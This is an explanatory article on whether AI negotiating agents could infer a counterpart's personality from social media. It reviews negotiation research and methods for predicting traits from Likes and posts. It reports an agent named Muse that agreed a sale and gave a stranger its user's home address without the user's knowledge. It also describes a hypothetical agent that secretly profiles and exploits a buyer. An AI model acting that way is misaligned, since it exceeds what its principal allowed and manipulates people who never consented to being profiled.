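# Inferring negotiators' personality and other traits from social media, and what it means for privacy

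## What does it mean to infer a negotiator's traits from social media?

Trait inference means estimating a person's lasting characteristics, such as how trusting or anxious they are, from traces of their behaviour and without asking them. Social media accounts hold many such traces, including posts, likes, contacts and the hours when someone is active, which together make up a person's digital footprint. Someone about to negotiate with a stranger might want to analyse that footprint first, and software can do so in seconds.

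Suppose a woman lists a used road bicycle for $400 on an online marketplace and leaves the haggling to a negotiating agent, which is software that makes, answers or recommends offers on someone's behalf. The woman, who is the agent's principal, would accept $320. A buyer, the counterpart, offers $300. He would pay up to $380 but has not said so. Before replying, the agent searches for his name, finds a public account and reads several years of posts. They are full of thanks and apologies, so the agent estimates that he is trusting and dislikes conflict. It counters in a warm tone at $375, instead of the $350 it would have asked without that estimate. He accepts, and never learns that the agent looked him up.

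The sale is invented, but agents that haggle for private sellers exist. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent named Muse in September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's promise that Muse can "negotiate on their behalf". Later that month Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer turned up late at night, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). The account doesn't suggest that Muse studied the buyer's personality.

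### From the footprint to the offer

The bicycle seller's agent must find the buyer's account, collect his digital footprint, estimate his traits, predict how someone with those traits bargains, and change its offers or tone accordingly. It can fail at any of these steps.

Finding the right account is hard because a marketplace name like "Mike R." fits thousands of people, and a photograph or home town rules out only some of them. If the agent picks the wrong account, it will infer a stranger's traits, and none of the later steps will reveal the mistake. Even the right account may be private, dormant or used only for work. People also choose what to post, so someone who apologises a lot in public may still haggle aggressively in private.

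A statistical model or a large language model then turns the footprint into estimated trait scores. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and can read posts and answer questions about their author. The scores contain error, which can be large for one buyer even if the average error over thousands of people looks small.

Even perfect trait scores help only if the traits matter in bargaining, and sometimes they don't. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared people with language models in disputes between a buyer and a seller. Among the people, no personality trait was significantly associated with the score a negotiator achieved or predicted who would walk away. Agreeableness did affect whether people accepted offers, but the effect depended on which role they played.

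The last step is adaptation, which works only if the agent can change its behaviour in a way that moves the price. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a small market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Items from sellers who did this fetched about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices, and the instructions had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for these. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less either. The agents bargained only with other AI agents, so the result does not show whether a tougher manner would work on a soft-hearted human.

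If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are made up, and a real estimate can be partly right, but the whole process can't be more reliable than its least reliable step.

### What the agent estimates

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five, five traits on which everyone falls somewhere between a low and a high end. The adjectives in the table come from *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), which lists everyday adjectives for each end as part of an experiment that gave personalities to AI agents. The last column only illustrates how a high scorer might behave in the bicycle sale.

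| Trait | High end | Low end | A high-scoring buyer might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative | reserved, quiet | chat about cycling before naming a price |
| Agreeableness | cooperative, trusting | critical, suspicious | believe the seller's account of the bicycle's condition |
| Conscientiousness | organized, thorough | careless, unreliable | check what similar bicycles cost |
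| Emotional stability | calm, secure | anxious, easily stressed | wait two days for an answer without raising the offer |
| Openness | curious, imaginative | practical, routine-oriented | consider swapping something instead of paying cash |

Many researchers name the fourth trait by its opposite pole, neuroticism.

These are matters of degree, so "he is agreeable" is less informative than it seems. For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected 1,030 chat negotiations among 846 people, each of whom filled in a short personality questionnaire beforehand. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same chats and reports an average agreeableness score of 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so the seller's agent learns something about the buyer only if it can tell how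 far he is from that average.

Social value orientation (SVO) is narrower. It is the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome, relative to their own, when dividing something. A simple way to write it is

U = (own payoff) + w × (other's payoff),

where U is how much the person values a division and w is the weight. Offer someone a choice between $60 for themselves with $20 for a stranger, and $50 each. The first option is worth 60 + 20w and the second 50 + 50w, so a person whose w is above one third takes the even split. Researchers call people who lean that way prosocial and the others proself. A standard test sorted the CaSiNo participants into 463 prosocial and 364 proself, and left 19 unclassified. SVO and agreeableness overlap but can come apart, since a trusting and pleasant buyer may still keep every dollar he can.

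The third kind of target is demographics: age, gender, education, ethnicity and wealth. These aren't personality traits, but an agent can guess them from the same footprint. It can work out someone's age from a post about a twenty-year school reunion, and frequent ski holidays may indicate wealth. For someone setting a price, the buyer's wealth may well matter more than their temperament.

Researchers usually check an inferred trait against self-report, the person's own answers to a questionnaire. The buyer might rate from 1 to 7 how well words like "warm" or "critical" describe him. Self-report is convenient, but people flatter themselves, so a model that matches their answers perfectly also reproduces the flattery.

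The comparison is normally a correlation, written r, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variance explained, or how much of the difference between people on one measure goes along with differences on the other. In the campsite chats, satisfaction with the deal and liking for the partner correlated at r = 0.70. The square of that is 0.49, so each accounts for about half the variance in the other. Agreeableness and satisfaction correlated at only r = 0.067, which squares to less than half of one percent. That second correlation was still statistically significant, because with about two thousand observations a relationship can be very probably real even when it is too weak to be useful for predicting what one buyer will do.

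### Dividing a sum and trading across issues

How useful a trait estimate could be depends on the kind of bargaining. In distributive bargaining, the parties divide a fixed sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The bicycle sale is distributive as long as only the price is negotiable. The seller would accept as little as $320 and the buyer would pay as much as $380, so they are dividing the $60 in between.

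Integrative bargaining covers several issues, so trades can leave both sides better off. The participants in CaSiNo played campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant had a high, a medium and a low priority, worth 5, 4 and 3 points per package. In one chat, the first camper most wanted water and least wanted firewood, while the second most wanted food and least wanted water. An even split would have been worth 18 points to each. After discussing what they needed, the first camper took all the water and one food package, for 19 points, and the second took all the firewood and two food packages, for 22. Their total was 41 points, compared with 36 for an even split and a maximum of 42. People often miss such trades because they assume that the other side wants the same things they do, which negotiation researchers call the fixed-pie bias.

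The bicycle sale can become integrative too. The seller may be moving on Friday and want a quick sale, while the buyer may want the lock and helmet included. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) separate the value that one negotiator claims from the value that both create, and note that the personality best suited to one may be wrong for the other. They cite earlier work by Barry and Friedman in which agreeableness was a liability in distributive bargaining but not in integrative bargaining. They also stress that results depend on the pairing, so a profile of the buyer alone misses the seller's influence on the outcome.

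### Where the proposal comes from

Researchers had the idea of adapting an agent's tactics to its opponent before the idea of looking that opponent up on social media. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Repeated Negotiating Agent that Treats People Individually*, had people play repeated ultimatum games against computer agents. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Asking for favours worked with prosocial players and backfired with more selfish ones. The researchers pointed out that an agent could learn such differences once and reuse them in later negotiations.

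An agent can also infer a counterpart's personality type from the bargaining itself, without social media data. *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling* (Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, 2020) describes a system that inferred an opponent's personality type, predicted the opponent's responses and adjusted its strategy. On a set of bargaining dialogues modelled on Craigslist sales, it reached agreement 20% more often than the comparison systems.

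In a 2021 analysis, Chawla, Clever and colleagues observed that studies from 2011 and 2014 had inferred personality and demographics from activity on Facebook and other networks. They suggested that an agent negotiating with a platform's users could therefore estimate the same attributes from past interactions and adapt its behaviour.

This was a remark about what a deployed agent might know. They did not build such an agent. Their experiment tested whether emotions expressed during a chat help to predict a negotiator's satisfaction and liking for the partner, over and above traits measured by questionnaire. They expected inferred traits to be less reliable than questionnaire answers, and even the questionnaire traits, together with demographics, explained only 2.4% of the variance in satisfaction. Although they proposed inferring attributes from social media, they concluded that these "are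 not sufficient" and that an agent should also follow the emotions in the conversation.

### What an agent could do with the estimate

The bicycle seller's agent used its estimate to exploit the buyer by taking more of the $60. Firms already do something similar with prices. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that combines traces left by a customer with data on the wider population to estimate what the customer would pay. Xie cites a field study by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%. Even so, more than 60% of consumers got a price below the uniform one. In these cases the seller estimates willingness to pay, which is a more direct target than personality.

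Xie contrasts this with an experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. The risk of losing future orders gives a firm with regular customers a reason to hold back that someone selling one bicycle to a stranger doesn't have.

The same estimate could help both sides. If the buyer looks prosocial, the agent might open by asking what he needs and offer to trade the helmet for a quick pickup. If the parties will meet again, they can also exchange favours over time. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2015), in *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value*, built an agent that does this and keeps a ledger of the favours, since repeated negotiations can benefit both sides in ways that a single one cannot. Given the 2018 finding about favours, such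 an agent could use an estimate of SVO to judge whether to ask for one. A less scrupulous agent could use the same estimate to choose whom to ask for favours that it will never return, and the buyer could not easily tell which agent he was facing.

An agent can also learn about its own principal. In Anthropic's market, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. One agent then bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste but not his needs. Learning about a principal raises fewer privacy problems, because the principal knows about the agent and can correct it, but some problems remain. Sataua notes that agents work better the more they know about a user, and perhaps also about that user's friends, family and colleagues.

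### Traits, moods and preferences

A social media footprint mixes traits, moods and preferences, which an agent needs to keep apart. Traits last for years, while moods pass, sometimes within one conversation. Preferences concern the current negotiation, such as how much the buyer wants the bicycle, by when, and with which extras.

It is easy to mistake a mood for a trait. If the buyer posted something furious last night about a cancelled train, a hasty reader would mark him as low in emotional stability, even though he is usually placid. *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) makes this distinction for SVO, which it treats as a measurable personality trait, separate from the transient changes in behaviour that come with emotions. Moods matter in bargaining too, but they are better inferred from the current chat, because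 an old post can't show how the buyer feels about the $375 he has just read.

Knowing a negotiator's personality may not reveal his preferences. *CaSiNo* assigned each camper's priorities at random, so an agreeable camper was as likely to need water as a disagreeable one, and even a perfect personality profile would have given no clue about which packages to offer. Outside the laboratory, though, people's tastes and circumstances do correlate with their age, income and temperament. A digital footprint can also reveal a preference directly. If the buyer wrote on Saturday that someone had stolen his bicycle and that he needs another by Monday to get to work, that post is probably more useful to the seller's agent than any estimate of his agreeableness.

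## Do personality and social motives affect how a negotiation turns out?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether personality affects bargaining, usually by giving people a personality questionnaire and then having them negotiate with a stranger. A questionnaire measures traits more directly than old social media posts can, so these experiments give a rough idea of the most an agent could gain from a good personality profile.

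The early experiments contradicted one another. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, cite a review of 16 experiments on authoritarianism, of which nine showed a link with bargaining and seven showed none. Two studies of Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others, had conflicting findings on whether it improves a negotiator's results. To get beyond isolated traits and simple games, Barry and Friedman measured all of the Big Five and used more realistic negotiations.

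### Haggling over one price

In the first experiment, 184 pairs of graduate management students bargained over the unit price of an industrial commodity. The seller could not go below $10 and the buyer could not go above $35, which left $25 to divide. A small part of the students' course grade depended on the result of the negotiation, which gave them some incentive to do well. Several weeks earlier, they had rated how accurately each of 100 adjectives described them.

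Barry and Friedman expected agreeable and extraverted students to do worse because of anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers by the first one mentioned. Someone who cares about getting on with the other side pays attention to what it says, including its opening price. Barry and Friedman also expected agreeable students to open with more modest demands.

More agreeable students did not make detectably more modest opening offers (the correlation between agreeableness and extremeness was −0.06). Extraversion and agreeableness mattered a little more when students responded to an offer. Among students who faced equally extreme opening offers, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted made counteroffers about 0.15 standard deviations closer to the opening offer, on average. For agreeableness, the difference was 0.10. The extremeness of the opening offer had at least five times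 as much influence on the counteroffer as either trait.

The table gives the correlation between each characteristic and the money a student gained.

| Characteristic | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Emotional stability | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Openness | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| Cognitive ability (business school admission test) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
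| Target price | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Of the Big Five correlations, only the one for extraverted buyers is statistically significant. To see the effect better, Barry and Friedman picked out 34 pairs in which one student was clearly extraverted and the other clearly introverted. The average price was $18.01 when the seller was the extravert and $23.07 when the buyer was. They suspected that buyers suffered more overall because a seller can open with a very high price, while a buyer can't offer less than zero.

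Agreeableness, the trait that the bicycle seller's agent looked for, barely predicted the price. Barry and Friedman still call it a liability, because agreeable students anchored more and agreeable sellers ended up with slightly less than other sellers did after similar opening offers. The effect is real but small. If gains in the bicycle sale varied in proportion to those in the experiment, a buyer one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would pay about $1 more out of the $60 at stake. A buyer equally far above average in extraversion would pay about $3.50 more.

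The seller would collect those few dollars without any profile, because the buyer bargains as he does. A profile is useful only if it leads the agent to act differently. If a high opening price works on almost everyone, and only slightly better on agreeable buyers, the agent should open high with everyone and doesn't need the profile. The profile would help if, say, the same opening price drove suspicious buyers away. Barry and Friedman's experiment can't measure that benefit, since the students had no profiles of their opponents.

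### Targets matter more than temperament

The target price, or aspiration, is by far the strongest predictor in the table. It is the deal a negotiator hopes for, beyond the minimum they would accept, and it accounts for about a third of the variance in what students gained. Some of that may be hindsight, because the students reported their targets after bargaining, and someone who got a good price may remember having aimed for it. Barry and Friedman accepted this risk because asking about targets beforehand might have influenced the students.

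Targets also changed the effect of agreeableness. Among sellers with low targets, the agreeable ones gained less, but agreeableness made little difference among those with high targets. Barry and Friedman argue that traits guide behaviour most when nothing else does. A trusting person with no particular price in mind will probably accommodate others out of habit, while one who has resolved to pay no more than $330 has a reason to keep refusing a higher price.

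The results only partly fit this explanation. As predicted, agreeable and extraverted students with low targets anchored more. But extraverted sellers with low targets got better prices than introverted ones, which Barry and Friedman had not predicted. They suggest that extraverts may be better at later tactics, such as declaring that they won't move any further. Among buyers, targets did not significantly alter the effect of any trait on gains.

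The bigger problem for a profiling agent is that target prices were almost unrelated to personality, with no trait correlating with them at more than 0.14 in either direction. Even an agent that knew the buyer's exact Big Five scores could barely use them to predict his target price.

The same may be true of his alternatives. A negotiator's best alternative is what they will do if the talks fail. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2022), calls it one of the greatest sources of power in a negotiation. If the buyer has already arranged to see a similar bicycle for $330, that limits what he will pay for this one, however trusting he is.

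### When there is something to trade

Barry and Friedman's second experiment used an integrative negotiation. In each of 49 pairs, one student represented the developer of a new shopping mall and the other represented a large store that might move in. They had to agree on a contract clause about how freely the store could use or sublet its space. Six pairs failed to agree. Two trained raters sorted the other 43 pairs' agreements by their value to each side and by how fully they served both sides' interests.

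Sociable traits may help here. Parties can trade only if they find out what each other wants, so talking a lot is useful rather than risky. Considerate negotiators also pay attention to the other side's needs and avoid personal attacks. But someone who dislikes conflict may not assert their own needs clearly enough for the other side to meet them, and Barry and Friedman thought this drawback might cancel the benefit.

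Neither agreeableness nor extraversion made a detectable difference when a developer negotiated with a store. A pair's combined agreeableness had a correlation of 0.00 with how well the agreement served both sides, and their combined extraversion had a correlation of 0.05. Combined cognitive ability, which hadn't mattered when students haggled over one price, had a correlation of 0.50. Finding a good trade mostly requires problem-solving, and there is no single opening number for a sociable person to anchor on. Oddly, when the developer's negotiator had higher cognitive ability, the store tended to do better and the developer, if anything, slightly worse.

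With only 43 agreements, Barry and Friedman could have missed a modest effect. In *Big Five personality traits in simulated negotiation settings*, Falcão and colleagues (2018) used two computerized negotiations, one competitive and one with room for joint gains. Agreeableness was among the most relevant traits in both, as a slight disadvantage in the competitive setting and an advantage in the cooperative one. For negotiations over several issues, then, the evidence ranges from no effect to some benefit, and it gives an agent no reason to think an agreeable counterpart is easy to exploit.

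Social motives bear more directly on negotiators' choices than the Big Five do. Barry and Friedman cite a 1995 experiment by De Dreu and Van Lange in which prosocial bargainers demanded less and conceded more than individualistic or competitive ones. Demanding less often leads to a bad deal in distributive bargaining, but in integrative bargaining its effect depends on how much the negotiator also cares about their own result. In a 2000 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many studies, De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon concluded that prosocial negotiators reached better joint outcomes than selfish ones as long as they were also reluctant to yield.

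CPA Academy's *Do individual differences matter in negotiations?*, an article for accountants, likewise reports that negotiators who cared about both sides did best, but only if they set ambitious goals. Those who aimed low to protect the relationship did worse. In the campsite task, two kind campers with low goals can take the even split and part as friends. If both insist on more, they have to discuss what they need, which is how they find the better trade. An agent that knew only a person's SVO could not tell whether a prosocial negotiator had ambitious or low goals.

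### Results from many experiments

In a meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that individual differences help predict how a negotiation turns out. They looked at what each negotiator gained, what the two gained jointly, and how both felt afterwards. Every Big Five trait except conscientiousness predicted at least one of these outcomes, as did cognitive ability and emotional intelligence. Most negotiation researchers believed by the early 2010s that individual differences hardly mattered. Sharma et al. concluded that this belief was mistaken and traced it to an early narrative review based on limited data.

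This shows that traits matter for some outcomes, but a profiling agent needs to know which outcomes and how strongly. A trait can predict how pleasant people found a negotiation without predicting the price, and a pooled correlation can be statistically significant but too small to act on. Sharma and colleagues did find stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory. That would make sense if, as Boothby and colleagues complain, most experiments use simplified role-plays between strangers. The experimenter usually assigns the reservation prices and facts, which leaves people less room to differ.

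Conscientiousness may matter more in negotiations that require preparation. Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *From Preparation to Performance*, suspected that it had looked irrelevant because earlier experiments gave people little to prepare. In a complex simulation that required a lot of planning, conscientious people planned more and claimed more value. An agent therefore can't assume that the same trait matters both in negotiating the price of a used bicycle, which takes little preparation, and in negotiating a company lease or a job offer, which takes a lot.

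### A stable skill that personality tests mostly miss

Some people may be consistently better negotiators than others, even if individual traits predict little. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a test of this by Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues. They divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five, and each student negotiated with everyone else in the group, using a different scenario each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

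That figure seems to clash with trait correlations near zero. The two measure different things, which is easier to see if each score is split into parts:

score = average + own skill + effect of the opponent + effect of this particular pairing + chance.

Researchers can estimate how much negotiating skill varies between people by watching them negotiate repeatedly, without knowing where the skill comes from. The 46% covers all of the negotiators' lasting characteristics, including those no questionnaire measures, while a trait correlation covers only one.

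Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole 46% is skill and that some trait correlates with this skill at 0.3. The trait then accounts for 9% of the differences in skill (0.3² = 0.09) and about 4% of the variation in scores (9% of 46%). So a personality test could predict very little of the variation in performance even if almost half of it came from the negotiators themselves.

Most of the characteristics that predict negotiation performance are not part of temperament. Elfenbein's (2015) review, *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, finds that the most reliable predictors are positive expectations and comfort with negotiating. Both can change with practice, so a profile built from five years of someone's posts may describe a less confident negotiator than they are now.

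Records of past deals would probably be more informative. *Driving a Bargain* (2024) compares what managers paid for their own cars with what others paid for the same model, year and mileage at the same dealership in the same month. Some managers consistently got better prices than others, and their results on cars correlated with their results in real estate deals. The better car buyers also obtained higher reimbursement rates at work for identical procedures. A marketplace that stores its users' past sales could estimate their bargaining skill without knowing anything about their personalities.

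### The pairing matters too

A negotiator may do well against most people and badly against a particular opponent. This is hard to measure because two people who have already bargained with each other remember what happened and won't approach a second round the same way. In the MBA study, each pair met only once, so an effect of the pairing would have been hard to separate from chance.

*On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) used twins to separate the effects of negotiators' own characteristics from the effects of who they were paired with. The研究 recruited 124 pairs at an annual twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. According to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018), each pair of twins sat in separate tents and haggled over fictional furniture. When one twin negotiated with a certain person, the other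 negotiated with that person's twin. If both twins did well against everyone, their own characteristics were probably the cause, but if they both did well against one pair and poorly against another, the cause was probably the pairing.

The pairing of negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. But individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the pairing did. Twins are not identical in every way, so the method probably misses some of both effects. Still, this was distributive bargaining over a price, as in the bicycle sale, so the pairing may influence what the buyer pays more than his own traits do.

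Negotiators may be better matched when their personalities are similar. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Similarity in Negotiations*, studied pairs who negotiated electronically and compared both sides' scores on agreeableness and extraversion. Pairs with similar scores expressed more positive emotion, reached agreement faster, reported less conflict and thought better of each other. This was true of two disagreeable people as well as two agreeable ones. Wilson and colleagues explain this by people's attraction to others like themselves. The findings don't imply that either side gets a better price.

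Elfenbein's later theory in *Individual differences in negotiation: A relational process model* describes how two negotiators' traits can interact. They choose whom to deal with, form expectations about each other, provoke each other, return or complement each other's behaviour, and respond differently to the same behaviour. An agreeable, trusting buyer might be generous with a friendly seller and furious with one he feels has taken advantage of him. If his results were averaged over many sellers, his agreeableness could appear to have no effect, even though it mattered in each sale.

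### Traits and emotions in the campsite chats

Chawla and colleagues compared how well a personality profile and the conversation predict people's feelings after the campsite chats. Participants rated their satisfaction and their liking for their partner from 1 to 5. The researchers first predicted these ratings from age, education, gender, ethnicity, SVO and the Big Five. They then added the emotions each person expressed in the chat, and finally the partner's emotions. To estimate the emotions, they used the language model T5 to score each message for joy, love, sadness, fear, anger and surprise.

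| Information used | Variance explained in satisfaction | Variance explained in liking |
|---|---|---|
| Traits and demographics | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Plus the person's own emotions | 9.5% | 15.4% |
| Plus the partner's emotions | 12.5% | 20.0% |

In practice, 2.4% is almost nothing. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.03 points, and predicting it from all the traits and demographics would still leave a typical error of about 1.02 points. Adding the emotions would reduce the error to about 0.96 points.

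Age was more strongly associated with both outcomes than any Big Five trait, including agreeableness. SVO was not significantly associated with either outcome, which is surprising if one expects prosocial people to enjoy cooperating. SVO could still affect bargaining, since prosocial and proself campers may have made different offers and been about equally happy with the results.

Expressed anger was the best single predictor among the emotions, with correlations of −0.22 with satisfaction and −0.30 with liking. But people often get angry because a negotiation is going badly, so much of the damage might already have happened by the time a camper wrote that the partner was being unfair. The emotions came from the entire chat, so the 12.5% overstates what an agent could have predicted at the start, when it has only a profile. Emotion is still useful because an agent can respond to it during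 the conversation.

The personality test had only ten questions, two for each trait, and a longer one might have predicted a little more. Many people also took part in more than one chat, and chat partners affect each other, so the roughly 2,000 observations are less independent than the significance tests assume. Barry and Friedman analyzed buyers and sellers separately to avoid this problem.

The outcomes here were feelings, which don't have to match economic results. For instance, Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026) found in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* that negotiators liked female partners more, although women and men did equally well economically.

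### Language models exaggerate the effect of personality

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins. They tell a model that it is, for example, "very trustful" or "a bit nervous" and let it negotiate with another model. This could be a cheap way to find out how an agent should treat different kinds of people, if the models behave as those people would.

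In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) generated 1,499 sales dialogues this way with GPT-4, using items and prices from Craigslist listings. Agreeableness had the largest effect. Agreeable sellers conceded more and earned less, with a rank correlation of −0.26 between agreeableness and the seller's gain. Huang and Hadfi concluded that the simulations generally matched human behaviour.

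The comparison with Barry and Friedman's students suggests otherwise. Among human sellers, the corresponding correlation was −0.06, less than a quarter as strong. Extraversion, which hurt human buyers' results the most, made almost no difference to simulated buyers' results (0.04). Huang and Hadfi also say Barry and Friedman found that conscientiousness improves results and that agreeableness and extraversion help in cooperative settings, but Barry and Friedman found none of these benefits.

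Part of the gap could come from the choice of personalities. Huang and Hadfi gave their agents every level of agreeableness equally often, including extremely low ones, whereas most people rate themselves as fairly agreeable. A wider range of personalities produces larger correlations. The instructions matter as well. A model told to be "stingy" and "distrustful", and to reflect this in the negotiation, will probably act out a stereotype of a disagreeable seller. A disagreeable human has no such instruction and may be keen to sell the sofa.

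*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* offers a fairer comparison between models and people, because the researchers drew the models' personalities from the range found among people and used the same scenario for both. They took 248 disputes in which people argued about a refund, negative reviews and an apology over a sports jersey that a buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. They then ran 1,000 simulated versions with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025.

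The human scores were unrelated to personality, but higher agreeableness was associated with clearly lower scores in all three models. The researchers had made agreeable agents give more weight to the apology, as agreeable people do, which may have contributed to the difference. The human sample was also too small to rule out a correlation as weak as the −0.07 that Barry and Friedman found. Even with these caveats, the models' strong and consistent effect does not resemble the human results.

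Personality did show in how people argued. Extraverted participants used more competitive statements, such as threats and appeals to rules. Anxious participants were less likely to accept an offer, while people who faced an anxious partner were more likely to accept one, perhaps to calm things down. The models reproduced few of these patterns, and none reproduced the effect of anxiety on accepting offers.

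Simulated tests may lead developers of negotiating agents to overestimate how useful personality profiling is. If the bicycle seller's agent had practised on thousands of simulated buyers, it would have learned that agreeable buyers reliably give in. It might then quote a friendly human buyer $375, and he might politely decline and buy a different bicycle.

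## How are personality traits estimated from likes, posts and networks?

A negotiating agent can estimate a buyer's agreeableness from his digital footprint in two ways. In the older, supervised method, the agent uses a statistical model that researchers have trained on the social media data and personality questionnaire answers of thousands of volunteers. In the newer method, the agent gives the buyer's posts to a large language model and asks it to rate his agreeableness.

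### Learning from volunteers

Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, describe the usual supervised procedure. Researchers give volunteers a questionnaire and get permission to collect their data. They turn each person's data into numbers and fit a model that predicts the questionnaire scores from those numbers. Then they test the model on people whose data was not used to fit it, usually by correlating its predictions with those people's questionnaire scores.

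Most of the data come from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let people take psychological tests and share the results with friends. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012 (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014, *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*). Some also let researchers use their Likes and status updates.

A Like is a click that shows approval of a page, photo or post. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) arranged the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 liked items. A cell held 1 if the person had liked that item and 0 if not. Only about ten million of the more than three billion cells held a 1.

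Most Likes are too rare to be informative on their own. Kosinski and colleagues therefore compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together and gives each person a score on each pattern. This left 100 numbers per person instead of 55,814. A linear regression then gives each of these numbers a weight:

predicted trait = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

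C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's scores on the patterns, and the β values are the weights, which are the same for everyone.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Suppose there are only four pages to like: a charity bake sale, thank-you cards, boxing and heavy metal. The compression leaves two patterns:

C₁ = 0.5 × (bake sale + cards + boxing + metal)

C₂ = 0.5 × (bake sale + cards − boxing − metal)

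C₁ measures how many pages someone likes, and C₂ measures whether they prefer the first two to the last two. The bicycle buyer likes everything except heavy metal, so his C₁ is 1.5 and his C₂ is 0.5. If the regression has produced weights of 0.1 and 0.4 and a β₀ of 5.2, his predicted agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 7 is

5.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.55.

If the average volunteer scores 5.3, the buyer looks slightly more agreeable than average.

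The weights come from the volunteers. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. With many predictors, some of those weights will reflect coincidences, such as three unusually kind volunteers who all happened to like the same band. Many researchers therefore use a penalised version called ridge regression, which minimizes

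Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣβ².

The second term grows with the size of the weights, and λ determines how much the term counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In the invented example, ordinary regression might have given C₂ a weight of 0.8, and the buyer would have scored 5.75. The penalty shrinks the weight and moves his score closer to the average. Kosinski and colleagues used ordinary regression on their 100 patterns, while Park and colleagues used ridge regression on thousands of overlapping predictors.

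Testing on new people matters because a flexible model can fit the people it was fitted on very well and fail with everyone else. Kosinski and colleagues split their sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test. One study in Marengo and Montag's collection, with 250 users and no such test, reported a correlation of 0.60 for agreeableness, about twice what the large studies found. Across the whole collection, however, testing on new people made no significant difference to the reported accuracy.

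### Likes against words

Kosinski and colleagues used Likes to predict the personality questionnaire scores of 54,373 people. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers also predicted demographic attributes, several of them much more accurately. A single Like was enough to predict better than chance, and each additional Like improved the predictions less than the one before.

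Likes predicted people's openness scores almost as well as an earlier score on the same questionnaire did. That standard was easy to approach, because the questionnaire had just 20 questions for five traits, and when people took it twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. For the other traits, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about half the correlation between two sittings of the test.

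Park and colleagues used status updates instead of Likes. Earlier researchers had mostly counted words in categories that psychologists had fixed in advance, such as words for positive emotion. Park and colleagues let the data determine which words mattered. They included emoticons, slang and phrases such as "happy birthday" whose words occur together more often than chance would suggest. A computer also sorted the vocabulary into 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. A person's use of a topic is

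p(topic, user) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | user),

summed over all words. If "grateful" makes up 1% of someone's words and belongs to a topic with probability 0.6, and "thanks" makes up 2% and belongs to it with probability 0.3, the two words together contribute 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.012. (These numbers are invented too.)

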